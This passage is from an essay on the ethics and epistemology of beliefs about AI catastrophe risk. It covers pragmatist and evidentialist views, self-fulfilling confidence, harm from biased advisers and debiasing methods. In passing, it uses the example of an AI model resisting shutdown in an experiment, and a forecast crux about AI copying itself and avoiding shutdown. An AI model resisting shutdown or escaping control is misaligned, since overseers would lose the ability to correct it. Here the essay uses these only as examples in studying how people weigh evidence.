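Modern pragmatists have gone further than James. In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) defends a principle she calls Equal Treatment, under which the same standards of rationality apply to holding a belief and to wearing a raincoat. If people should wear a raincoat when doing so has the highest expected value, they should also hold whichever belief has the highest expected value, even if the evidence is against it.

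Rinard imagines a machine with three buttons. One takes you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, one plays a favourite guitar album, and one makes you believe in an afterlife, although you have strong evidence against it. You learn that all three are linked to happiness. Most people would think it rational to press the first two. Rinard argues that pressing the third can be rational for the same reason, and so can holding the resulting belief.

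Her main argument is that a single standard for everything is simpler than a special one for belief. A single standard also explains why evidence normally matters, since people with true beliefs usually get more of what they want. She compares always following the evidence to always singing in tune, which is nearly always wise, but not if a tyrant will torture the singer for it.

Real people have no such machine, but they have some influence over what they believe, such as by choosing which evidence to attend to and whom to spend time with (Rinard 2018, *Equal treatment for belief*). Someone frightened by AI could stop reading about it and make friends with optimists.

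Equal Treatment does not justify wishful thinking in general because, as Rinard points out, wanting something to be true is different from benefiting from believing it. She would like to be able to fly off her roof, but believing that she could would be disastrous. Similarly, nearly everyone wants AI to be safe, but a false belief that it is safe might help a retired teacher but be disastrous if held by a safety inspector.

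Many philosophers prefer a compromise, on which a comforting belief can be rational in a practical sense but irrational in an epistemic sense, which concerns truth or knowledge. Rinard objects that people would then be required both to hold a belief and not to hold it, which is impossible. But she leaves open whether rationality and morality can conflict. If they can, a selfish official might have a rational belief that is morally wrong to hold, and her own view faces the same problem. Anyone who accepts that conflict can also accept one between practical and epistemic rationality.

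Singh, in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, denies that evidentialists treat belief as a special case, since other attitudes also seem to have their own standards. A bribe of $1,000 to fear a kitten would be a reason to want to fear it, but it would not make the kitten frightening. Rinard responds by extending her principle to emotions. She suggests that people should sometimes avoid anger even at a real injustice, if the anger would only make things worse. Whether her view is simpler therefore depends on whether belief is more like the raincoat case or the kitten case.

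### Whether comfort can be a reason at all

Thomas Kelly challenges pragmatism in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (2002), which asks whether the expected consequences of a belief can affect its rationality. As Rinard summarises his argument, the rationality of a belief depends on what it is based on, and nobody can base a belief on its benefits. For example, an anxious researcher might look for reassuring studies to help them sleep. But if they find some and become less worried, they base the new belief on the studies.

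Rinard replies that people do base beliefs on benefits. Some religious people say they believe because faith gives their lives meaning. The philosopher Roger White reports that as a child he decided there were no monsters under his bed because believing this would make his life easier. These examples are hard to judge, since people often misreport why they believe things. A child who decides there are no monsters may also just have stopped thinking about them.

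Kelly's other challenge comes from his 2003 paper *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*. Suppose you plan to see a film and don't want to know how it ends, but someone tells you. You now have a reason to believe that it ends that way, although the belief serves none of your goals and spoils the film for you. Similarly, someone who would rather not know how dangerous AI is but accidentally reads a convincing study seems to have a reason to believe it.

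A pragmatist like Rinard can answer that nothing is a reason to believe the film's ending unless the belief does some good, but this seems hard to accept. Other philosophers say the reason comes from the goals of a group. People rely on each other for information, so a community needs its members to follow the evidence even when one of them would rather not. This explains the film example well, but accepting it means giving up much of the argument for believing something because it is privately comforting.

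Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, observes that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, they immediately turn to whether it is true, and the answer settles whether to believe it. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing, for example, looks outside. Philosophers call this transparency. Shah also claims that a consideration is a reason for someone to believe something only if it could move them to believe it as a premise in their reasoning about what to believe. Since only considerations that bear on truth can do this, Shah concludes that only evidence can be a reason for belief.

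Pragmatists could answer that transparency is just a quirk of human psychology, but Shah thinks it comes from the concept of belief itself. A belief is correct if and only if it is true, so anyone who asks whether to believe something is already asking whether it is true. Imagining has no such standard, which is why people can decide to imagine snow without looking outside. A general desire for truth can't explain transparency either. A husband may care more about his marriage than about the truth, but when he asks himself whether to believe that his wife is faithful, he still has to ask whether she is.

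Shah accepts that comfort can change beliefs, provided it does so outside conscious reasoning, which fits Kunda's account of how people reach the conclusions they want. Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because they could gain eternal happiness and had little to lose. Shah says that someone who accepts this has learned only that it would be good for them to believe. They may then go to church until they do believe, but the bet causes the belief without being a reason for it. A worried engineer who deliberately spends time with optimists would be doing the same.

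Shah's argument needs adjusting to apply to a p(doom), because a credence of 10% isn't true or false, so truth can't be its standard of correctness. An evidentialist could say that a credence is correct if it matches the strength of the evidence. The question "what should my p(doom) be?" would then become "how likely is a catastrophe?", and comfort has no bearing on the answer.

Critics doubt that Shah has proved anything against pragmatists. Rinard says that a person with the three-button machine could know there is no afterlife and still ask whether to believe in one, so anyone who assumes transparency is already assuming that Rinard is wrong. Yamada, in *A New Argument for Evidentialism?*, also thinks Shah's argument begs the question. *A new argument for pragmatism?* goes further and argues that Shah's requirement on reasons is a problem for evidentialists too, and that only pragmatists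 can adapt their view to meet it.

The dispute between evidentialists and pragmatists may be impossible to settle. Rinard, in *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), doubts that any argument for pragmatism could convince someone already drawn to evidentialism. But the two sides disagree less about AI than one might expect from their principles. Both can accept that a frightened person has good reason to stop reading about extinction and that an inspector should follow the evidence.

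### Errors that help

A distorted belief can sometimes help a person gain knowledge. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti calls an irrational belief "epistemically innocent" if it brings a significant epistemic benefit that the person could not easily have got in another way. For example, excessive optimism may keep people engaged with a difficult problem long enough to learn something about it. Calling a belief innocent means that criticism of it should take the benefit into account, not that the belief is justified.

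Suppose a safety researcher's evidence warrants a 20% chance of AI catastrophe, but believing that would leave them too distressed to work. They believe 10% instead, spend a year running experiments, and learn how a dangerous behaviour develops. Their optimism made their estimate less accurate but helped them learn something else. It still isn't innocent in Bortolotti's sense if a holiday, a supportive colleague or a therapist would have kept them working just as well. And if the experiments are about how dangerous AI is, the same optimism may also distort how they interpret the results.

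Other defenders of optimism appeal to happiness. In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people overrate themselves, their control over events and their future, and that these "positive illusions" help keep them well. In 1994 Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied that the evidence was weak. Much of it relied on people's own reports, and someone who exaggerates their talents may exaggerate their happiness too. Colvin, Block and David Funder later found that people who rated themselves more favourably than others rated them tended to have poorer social skills.

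Later research partly supported each side. A large 2019 review by Michael Dufner and colleagues found that people who see themselves too favourably tend to report greater wellbeing, but that the benefits for their relationships are less clear. David de Meza and Chris Dawson used a long-running British survey to compare people's financial expectations with how their finances turned out. People with accurate expectations had higher wellbeing than either optimists or pessimists. These are correlations, so they don't show that mistaken expectations made anyone unhappy.

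On Rinard's view, this research helps to decide whether people should have positive illusions, whereas an evidentialist would say it could show only that having them is pleasant. Either way, it has little bearing on AI, because the illusions in these studies mostly concern a person's own talents and prospects, not the fate of the world.

### If comfort counts, so does vigilance

Pessimism has benefits too, such as the extra care that defensive pessimists take. If comfort can justify believing that the chance of AI catastrophe is 4% when the evidence supports 8%, then the value of vigilance can justify believing it is 16%. Some people unconsciously overestimate risk out of caution, and this reasoning would have them do so deliberately.

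James saw that his argument could support pessimism as well as hope. He was defending hope when he asked what proof there was that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear", but a pessimist can ask what proof there is that dupery through fear is so much worse.

An optimist might reply that vigilance doesn't require a false belief. Airline pilots go through their checklists before every flight without believing the plane will probably crash, because they know how bad a crash would be. This is a good reply, but it applies to comfort too. People who know they will die still manage to enjoy their lives, mostly by thinking about other things. And hope requires only that a good outcome be possible, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% can still hope it won't happen.

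The symmetry doesn't refute pragmatism, since reasons for action often conflict too, and people weigh them. But it creates a problem for anyone who listens to experts. Suppose ten experts have the same evidence, and each adopts the estimate most useful for their own life. The anxious ones might say 2% and the inspectors 30%. A listener would then learn something about the experts' temperaments and jobs, but very little about AI.

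### Private believers and advisers

The benefits of a belief usually go to the person who holds it, while the harm may fall on others. A retired teacher who lowers their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 1% gains peace of mind and may never make a decision that depends on the estimate. A government adviser who does the same could influence policy, and other people could be harmed if the new estimate is too low.

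Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would avert a loss of 100, so it is worth taking if the risk is above 5%. An adviser whose evidence supports a risk of 8% has come to believe it is 4%, and honestly reports that figure. The government does nothing and faces an expected loss of 8 instead of paying 5, so the adviser's optimism has left it worse off by 3 in expectation. Overestimating the risk can do as much harm.

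| Risk the evidence supports | Adviser's report | Government's choice | Expected cost | Lowest possible cost | Loss caused by the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | no precaution | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2% | 6% | precaution | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 30% | 15% | precaution | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3% | 1% | no precaution | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If a unit is $1 billion, the optimistic adviser's peace of mind would have to be worth $3 billion to make up for the error in the first row. A pragmatist who counts everyone's interests will therefore condemn the adviser, as Clifford does. A pragmatist who counts only the adviser's interests might call the belief rational, but could still call it immoral.

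The error does no harm in the last two rows, because it doesn't change the decision. But advisers can't rely on this, since they often don't know what the threshold is. Häggström discusses a threshold proposed by Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. Someone with that threshold would go ahead if told 1% and stop if told 3%.

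Small errors in estimating risk also add up over many releases. Häggström warns that if companies applied such a threshold to each new model separately, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. If the risks are independent, 35 releases at 2% each carry a total risk of about 51%. An adviser who put the risk of each release at only 1% would estimate the total at about 30%.

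Clifford would not excuse even the retired teacher. He thought no belief is entirely private, because people pass their beliefs on and because believing one thing for comfort makes a person more credulous about others. The first claim is often too strong, and the second is a guess about psychology. A person who never discusses AI and has no influence over it does little harm by being too hopeful. But if each of a survey's 1,000 respondents lowers their estimate by six percentage points for comfort, the average also falls by six points, although each person moves it by only 0.006 points.

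Few AI experts keep their beliefs about catastrophe private. They answer surveys, teach students, review safety plans and talk to journalists. An expert who wants to believe something for comfort could at least keep their p(doom) to themselves, because other people may use a published estimate to make decisions.

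## When confidence changes the outcome

The strongest case for optimism concerns outcomes that depend on how confident people are. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, James imagines a climber who can escape a mountainside only by making a terrible leap. A confident climber will jump well and probably make it, while one who doubts will hesitate, tremble and fall. Telling the climber to believe whatever the evidence supports doesn't help much, because the chance of success depends partly on what the climber believes.

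### When a belief matches the chance it creates

Let *b* be the climber's confidence, from 0 to 1, and suppose the chance of making the leap is 0.4 + 0.2*b*. Confidence improves the climber's chance, but the two are equal only when *b* = 0.4 + 0.2*b*, so *b* = 0.5. A climber who feels certain has a 60% chance, which is higher than the 50% chance of a climber with accurate confidence but lower than the 100% they expect. If the climber noticed the gap and lowered their confidence to 60%, their chance would fall to 52%, and further corrections would bring both numbers towards 50%.

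Now suppose that confidence works like a switch. The chance is 20% if confidence is below one half and 80% otherwise.

| Climber's confidence | Chance if confidence helps gradually | Chance if confidence works like a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 44% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 56% | 80% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% |

With the switch, a climber is right whether they believe the chance is 20% or 80%. Evidence about the width of the gap and the climber's past jumps can show how the switch works, but an undecided climber can't use it to choose between the two beliefs.

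### Choosing between two accurate beliefs

Philosophers have mostly discussed beliefs that guarantee their own truth. In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) uses the example of a millionaire who will give you $1 million if you believe that you will be a millionaire. You will be right if you believe it, and you will also be right if you believe that you won't be one, assuming you have no other way to get rich.

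David Velleman concludes that people in this position may believe whatever they want. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman thinks intentions are beliefs of this kind. On this view, to intend to go running is to believe that you will go as a result of that belief.

Paul Grice objected in 1971 that you need evidence that you will be a millionaire before you can believe it, but you get that evidence only by already believing it. Since you don't believe it yet, the evidence seems to show that you will stay poor. Antill replies that this treats your beliefs as fixed before you start thinking, when your thinking is what will settle them. You also can't just check what you believe, because to work out whether you believe that you will be a millionaire, you ask whether you will be one, and that depends on whether you believe it. Antill concludes that the evidence doesn't support belief,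 disbelief or even suspending judgement.

However, Antill rejects Velleman's solution because you were trying to find out whether you will be a millionaire, and knowing that whichever belief you choose will be true doesn't tell you that. Antill proposes that people should instead believe whatever would be best if true. This differs from wishful thinking because someone with a self-fulfilling belief can decide the outcome, while a wishful thinker has no control over it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding in a similar way. A player predicts that they will lose by considering evidence that they are likely to, but decides to lose by considering reasons for losing.

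Antill's account covers only beliefs that guarantee their own truth. Believing the chance of success is 80% doesn't guarantee success, since the climber still falls one time in five. But the reasoning seems to carry over to the switch, because an estimate of 80% is accurate once the climber holds it. The climber can choose that estimate because surviving would be better, without believing anything against the evidence. This defence of optimism fails when confidence helps only gradually, because then 50% is the only accurate estimate.

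### How much confidence helps

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested whether confidence improves performance. They gave people a practice test, then told a random half that they would probably get 70% of the real test right and the other half 30%. Other participants, who knew how the researchers had formed the groups, predicted how each group would score. The table shows the gaps between the two groups in percentage points.

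| Test | People tested | Gap in expected score | Gap in actual score | Gap that others predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 102 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Mathematics, online | 203 | 21.9 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Mathematics, in person | 109 | 13.5 | 0.4 | 28.9 |

In the climber's formula, each extra point of confidence raises the chance of success by 0.2 points. In these tests, each extra point of expected score raised the actual score by about 0.15, 0.06 and 0.03 points, and none of the gaps in actual scores was statistically significant. But confidence made people persist longer in a further experiment, so it may matter more in research that takes years, where people can fail by giving up too soon.

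Tenney and colleagues also asked 80 people how optimistic various characters should be. One character, Jane, had invested in a business with a 65% chance of success. People recommended more optimism for characters who needed motivation to work hard than for those with important decisions to make.

This is sensible advice. Suppose James's climber could instead wait for a rescue team, with a 70% chance of survival. In the gradual example, certainty would raise the chance of a successful leap from 50% to 60%, but it would also persuade the climber to leap when waiting was safer. James's original climber can't make this mistake because there is no other way off the mountain, but a company deciding whether to build superintelligence can, because it has the option to wait.

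### Resolving against the odds

As Morton and Paul explain in *Grit* (2019), the philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks that people who sincerely resolve to do something should believe they will do it, even if most people who make the same resolution fail. He thinks something similar about promises, such as a couple's vow to stay together although they know how many marriages end in divorce. He holds this view because these actions are up to the people who commit to them. He thinks someone who has resolved to run a marathon should decide whether they will finish by considering why it matters to them, not how many runners drop out. The dropout rate can still be a reason to train harder or not to enter.

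Marušić counts an action as up to you only if you won't fail as long as you keep trying. Morton and Paul object that people with difficult goals rarely know whether their goals meet this condition. A new doctoral student can't tell whether effort will be enough to earn a PhD, and can be sincerely committed while doubting that it will. It is much clearer that no researcher can be sure of preventing an AI catastrophe by trying, so resolving to prevent one doesn't entitle anyone to believe that it won't happen.

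Morton and Paul defend a more modest kind of confidence. They argue that people often give up because they conclude from setbacks that they will fail, not because their willpower runs out. In one experiment they cite, men's usual lead over women on a spatial reasoning test disappeared when everyone had to answer every question, which suggests less confident people had been skipping questions they could have answered.

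Everyone needs a standard for how much evidence it takes to change their mind, and Morton and Paul think that more than one standard is often reasonable. Someone committed to a difficult goal may therefore demand stronger evidence of failure than an impartial observer would. The value of perseverance can justify this standard, but the person can't use it as a reason to believe they will succeed. They should still quit if the evidence of failure is strong enough. Morton and Paul add that people facing poverty or severe discrimination may do better to respond to setbacks sooner.

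A demanding standard is risky when the evidence arrives in small pieces. Suppose a researcher gives a safety method a 40% chance of working, and then ten independent experiments fail. Each failure is 1.3 times as likely if the method doesn't work as if it does. No single failure looks decisive, but after all ten the researcher should give the method only about a 5% chance. Morton and Paul recommend reconsidering plans periodically, which would solve the problem if the researcher then looked at all ten failures together.

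*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul neglect the role of freedom, and so struggle to explain how people's reasoning before they commit to a goal fits with their reasoning afterwards. For example, their student might judge the same dropout rate by one standard before enrolling and by another the day after. Even if this objection fails, Morton and Paul's argument supports confidence only in a person's own project, whereas a p(doom) is mostly about what everyone else will do.

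### One person's confidence and a public forecast

Suppose a safety researcher's confidence raises their project's chance of success from 50% to 60%, and that success would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%. Their confidence then lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points on average. This may be a good reason to be confident about the project, but it can't justify lowering their p(doom) from 20% to 10%, a change a thousand times as large.

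If governments believe a forecast, it could have a much larger effect and might even make itself inaccurate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they restrict AI, and that they will restrict it only if they accept a forecast of at least 10%. No single forecast would then stay accurate once governments accepted it, because a forecast of 20% would lead to restrictions that lower the chance to 2%, and a forecast of 2% would lead to inaction, which leaves the chance at 20%.

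A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional estimates, 20% without restrictions and 2% with them. Some warnings already include a condition. Axios quotes Paul Christiano on what he expects "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and the survey at Nate Soares's Harvard event asked about the risk from "unimpeded" AI development.

Motives are harder to detect when a forecast doesn't state whether it assumes restrictions on AI. A forecaster who wants restrictions can report a 20% chance of catastrophe while expecting them to be adopted, and one who opposes restrictions can report 2% while expecting none. If restrictions work, the people whose warnings led to them may look like alarmists.

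Public alarm may also have less effect on policy if it divides people by party. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If concern comes to signal political identity, as Kahan's theory suggests it could, conservatives may resist restrictions on AI partly because liberals want them.

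### Whether pessimism makes people give up

Alarm can't prevent a disaster if it leads people to believe that nothing can be done. Dario Amodei raised this worry in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which calls doom a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a podcast episode criticising the essay, Liron Shapira accused Amodei of a straw man about inevitability.

Soares's behaviour supports the critics. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) describes leading pessimists as moving towards "a sort of fatalism", and quotes Soares's view that "we've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. Seven months later Soares was at Harvard, still trying to persuade people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate afterwards was 70%, yet 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen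 to attend, and agreeing did not commit them to do anything, but we would not expect this result if high estimates usually made people give up.

The general public may be more fatalistic. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles asks why people who expect extinction carry on as before. Fatalism is one possible explanation, but people may also keep using chatbots because one person quitting would make humanity no safer, and some may have hardly thought about their survey answers.

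Fatalists believe that nothing they do will matter, which is different from believing that a catastrophe is likely. Someone who thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 90% to 60% has far more reason to campaign for it than someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 10% to 9%. Similarly, in the surveys of apocalyptic beliefs, people's support for prevention depended on whether they thought humans or divine forces would end the world.

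Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, criticises technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society has to adapt. She argues that it makes change seem inevitable when people are choosing it. Determinism can make optimists passive too, since someone certain that AI will go well has as little reason to act as someone certain that it will go badly. Evidence that a particular safety measure works would help a fatalist more than a lower p(doom) would.

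### Hope and acceptance

People can get some of the benefits of confidence without changing their credence. Philip Pettit (2004) compares hope to taking precautions. A cautious person acts as if a bad outcome were more likely than they believe, and a hopeful person does the same with a good outcome. This keeps the hopeful person from losing heart at every piece of bad news.

Adrienne Martin's *How We Hope* (2014) describes two patients with terminal cancer who join a trial of a drug that has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Both want to be cured and agree about the odds. One takes part mainly to help future patients, while the other says the hope of a cure keeps her going. Martin thinks the difference is that the second patient treats the small chance as good enough to justify thinking about a cure and planning around it. Two safety researchers could likewise agree that the chance of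 catastrophe is 60% but differ greatly in how hopeful they are.

Another substitute is acceptance, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise when deciding what to do. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Michael Bratman added that people can accept a claim in one context and not in another. Someone planning building work may assume that every contractor will charge the highest price quoted, but not when betting on the final bill. Similarly, one team at an AI company could plan its experiments on the premise that a safety method works while another tries to break it on the premise that it doesn't. Both teams could still report the same 40% chance that it works.

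Hope and acceptance may not help James's climber, whose legs may stay steady only if the climber feels sure. The climber might do better to stop thinking about the odds and jump. Bratman argues that people generally do better if they reconsider their plans only when a significant problem arises. Morton and Paul reply that people with long projects need to reconsider more often, because quitting is often the right decision.

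People can also come to believe a premise they had only accepted, as the tournament debaters did after 15 minutes of preparation. So a researcher who has worked for years on the premise that a safety method will succeed has some reason to distrust their own estimate of its chances.

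## What individual forecasters can do to correct themselves

A researcher who suspects that hope, dread or loyalty has shifted their p(doom) can try "debiasing", psychologists' term for any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgment. Nobody can check whether debiasing makes forecasts of extinction more accurate, so the evidence comes from other tasks. In most of those tasks, people make mistakes through careless thinking and have little reason to want a particular answer.

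### Considering the opposite

Forecasters can ask themselves what they would think if the evidence had pointed the other way. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this technique in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling participants to consider the opposite, or giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious, reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, perhaps because most people think they are already being fair.

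Suppose an AI model resists shutdown in an experiment, and an optimist dismisses the experiment as artificial. The optimist can ask whether they would have said the same if the model had complied. A pessimist who finds the result alarming can ask whether they would have accepted the experiment as evidence of safety if the model had complied. These questions address motivated reasoning as well as carelessness, because people with a preferred conclusion tend to look for flaws only in unwelcome evidence.

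Later studies have had mixed results. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (2025), people trained to think in opposites were better at working out a hidden rule. But in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), considering the opposite only partly corrected for a high anchor. It lowered people's average rating of a supplier on cost from 6.21 to 5.75, but made no clear difference to their rating of its service. Participants in these studies had no obvious reason to prefer one answer, so the results are limited evidence about motive.

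Another problem is that the technique may work simply by making people less certain, as *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) suggests. A superforecaster who lists reasons to expect a catastrophe might then move from 0.4% to 5% without learning anything new. It is safer for forecasters to use the technique to recheck how they judged each piece of evidence, and to change their estimate only if one of those judgements changes.

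### Training in forecasting

The best evidence that training improves real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US government between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers could answer 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group up to an hour of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, and revise forecasts according to the strength of new evidence.

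The group trained in probability was more accurate in all four years. Training improved its Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. The gains are useful but modest. For someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens, a 10% improvement is equivalent to having said 71.5%.

Mellers et al. found that training improved both calibration and resolution. Well-calibrated forecasters are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%, and forecasters with good resolution give clearly higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The advantage from training lasted through each nine-month tournament and applied to many different questions.

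This training mainly targets careless thinking. Its most useful lesson is to compare an event with similar past events, and in the final year, forecasters who said they had done this tended to be more accurate. The lesson is hard to apply to AI because AI experts disagree about which past events are similar, so they can choose whichever comparison suits them. A forecaster could reduce this freedom by listing several comparisons before working out the probability each one implies, and then reporting them all.

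### Games and videos about bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared an hour-long computer game with a half-hour video. In one version of the game, players searched for a missing neighbour, and after each level they received feedback on their own biases and more practice. The video explained the same biases and suggested remedies, but gave no feedback. The researchers tested people before training, immediately afterwards, and two or three months later.

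| Biases | Training | Reduction immediately | Reduction later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring evidence for one's own view, thinking oneself less biased than others, blaming behaviour on character | game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| The same | video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, assuming others think alike | game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| The same | video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

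The game also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, on types of problem it had not covered, and the improvement lasted at least eight weeks. However, everyone received some training, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before.

Sellier et al. (2019) had 290 graduate students play a game designed to reduce confirmation bias, either before or after they solved a business case in one of their courses. Those who had already played were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution that fitted their first hypothesis. The students did not know that the case was a test of bias, so the result is better evidence that the training carries over to new tasks than a result from people who know they are being tested.

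*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose work resembles forecasting AI catastrophe. More than half of one European country's national risk analysts attended a 40-minute training session, which included a case based on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Their confirmation bias fell, both on questions about national risks and on other questions. But the researchers retested them only on the same day and had no untrained group for comparison.

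Reviews suggest that the typical benefit is smaller. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations across 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. All the studies had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and the researchers doubted how well the lessons would carry over outside the classroom. According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), feedback and training on several biases at once helped most.

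Individual studies also differ on whether teaching people about a bias helps. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) found that teaching high school students not to see causes where there were none had a benefit six months later on a different task. But *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) found that a four-and-a-half-minute video didn't reduce the bias it explained.

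None of this shows that training would help an engineer whose savings depend on AI being safe. The confirmation-bias tests that Morewedge and Heerma van Voss used were mostly puzzles about rules and causes, and nobody's savings or career depended on the answers.

### The predictable-updating test

In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, described a test that people can apply to their own estimates. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a better AI model came out, even if they had expected AI to improve. Seeing an improvement they already expected should not have changed their estimates much.

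The test relies on the rule behind the examples of cruxes, that a consistent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an optimist at 2% thinks there is a 50% chance that new models will move them to 10%, and that otherwise they will stay at 2%. The average is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

The optimist should therefore already be at 6%. If they are sure that 2% is right, they must think a move to 10% is at most 20% likely, because a 20% chance of reaching 10% alone contributes 2% to the average. In general, nobody should think there is more than a one-in-five chance that their credence will grow fivefold, or a one-in-ten chance that it will grow tenfold.

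The same rule applies to pessimists who expect to become less worried. Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 60% and is sure that none will happen before 2030. They think there is a 70% chance that safety research will have lowered their estimate to 30% by then, and that otherwise it will stay at 60%. The average is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 39%, so their estimate should be 39% now. If a catastrophe could happen before 2030, the average also has to include that possibility, as a credence of 100%, so it is not a mistake for the pessimist to expect to be less worried if they survive.

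Carlsmith found the problem in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI were built. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

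Forecasters can sometimes predict which way their estimates will probably move without being inconsistent. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be deadly, so they estimate an 8% chance of dying. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign further down the river. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower it to zero, so the average is still 8%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches.

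The rule also limits how often an estimate should rise and fall. A consistent person whose estimate is 20% can give at most a two-thirds chance that it will ever reach 30%, and once it does, at most a seven-eighths chance that it will fall back to 20%. The chance of ten round trips is therefore below 0.5%. A researcher could record their p(doom) and their mood every week. If the estimate keeps moving between 20% and 30%, especially if it follows their mood, they are probably responding to something other than evidence.

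The test can't show which of two inconsistent estimates is wrong. Someone who is afraid of flying may know they will think a crash is more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate now. An optimist who expects to be alarmed by future AI has to decide whether they are overlooking something today or will panic later. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because that person will have seen more evidence.

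A stubborn person can also pass the test, because someone who is at 0% or 99% and expects to stay there is consistent, however much hope or fear has influenced the estimate. And people who discover that an old estimate was much too low or too high should correct it immediately, even if they would once have thought such a large change very unlikely.

### Promising to reconsider

Forecasters can make it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence by writing down in advance what would change their minds. Research on hiring provides some support for this. Axt and To cite a study in which evaluators who committed to selection criteria beforehand no longer showed gender bias. Committing in advance addresses motive more directly than training does, but a hiring decision is much simpler than a forecast of extinction.

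In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in June 2025, a writer called Valentine proposed that people focused on doom commit to pausing and seriously reconsidering if January 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today". Valentine worried that pessimists might otherwise keep saying that disaster was just around the corner and never have to reconsider. Valentine compared the commitment to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a chosen level. Investors place these orders in advance because they may not want to sell when the time comes.

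One reader reasonably objected that most people who expect advanced AI soon expect it between 2032 and 2037, so they would learn little from reaching 2028 safely. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, including a 5% chance that it happens before 2028. If 2028 arrives without one, their estimate should fall only to 45/95, or about 47%.

Valentine also admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". By late 2026, AI had solved famous mathematical problems but had not caused a catastrophe, so people could already disagree about whether the situation had changed. Valentine noted that if it does look unchanged in 2028, pessimists could say their warnings had worked.

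Optimists could make a matching promise to reconsider in January 2028 if AI has kept surpassing their forecasts and they still find new reasons to call the danger remote, but it would be just as vague. Both sides would do better to name the same observable event, a deadline and the estimates they would move to. For example, they could use the adversarial collaboration's crux about whether testers will report by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

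| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that testers report this | 20% | 70% |
| New estimate if they do | 6% | 56% |
| New estimate if they don't | 1% | 36% |

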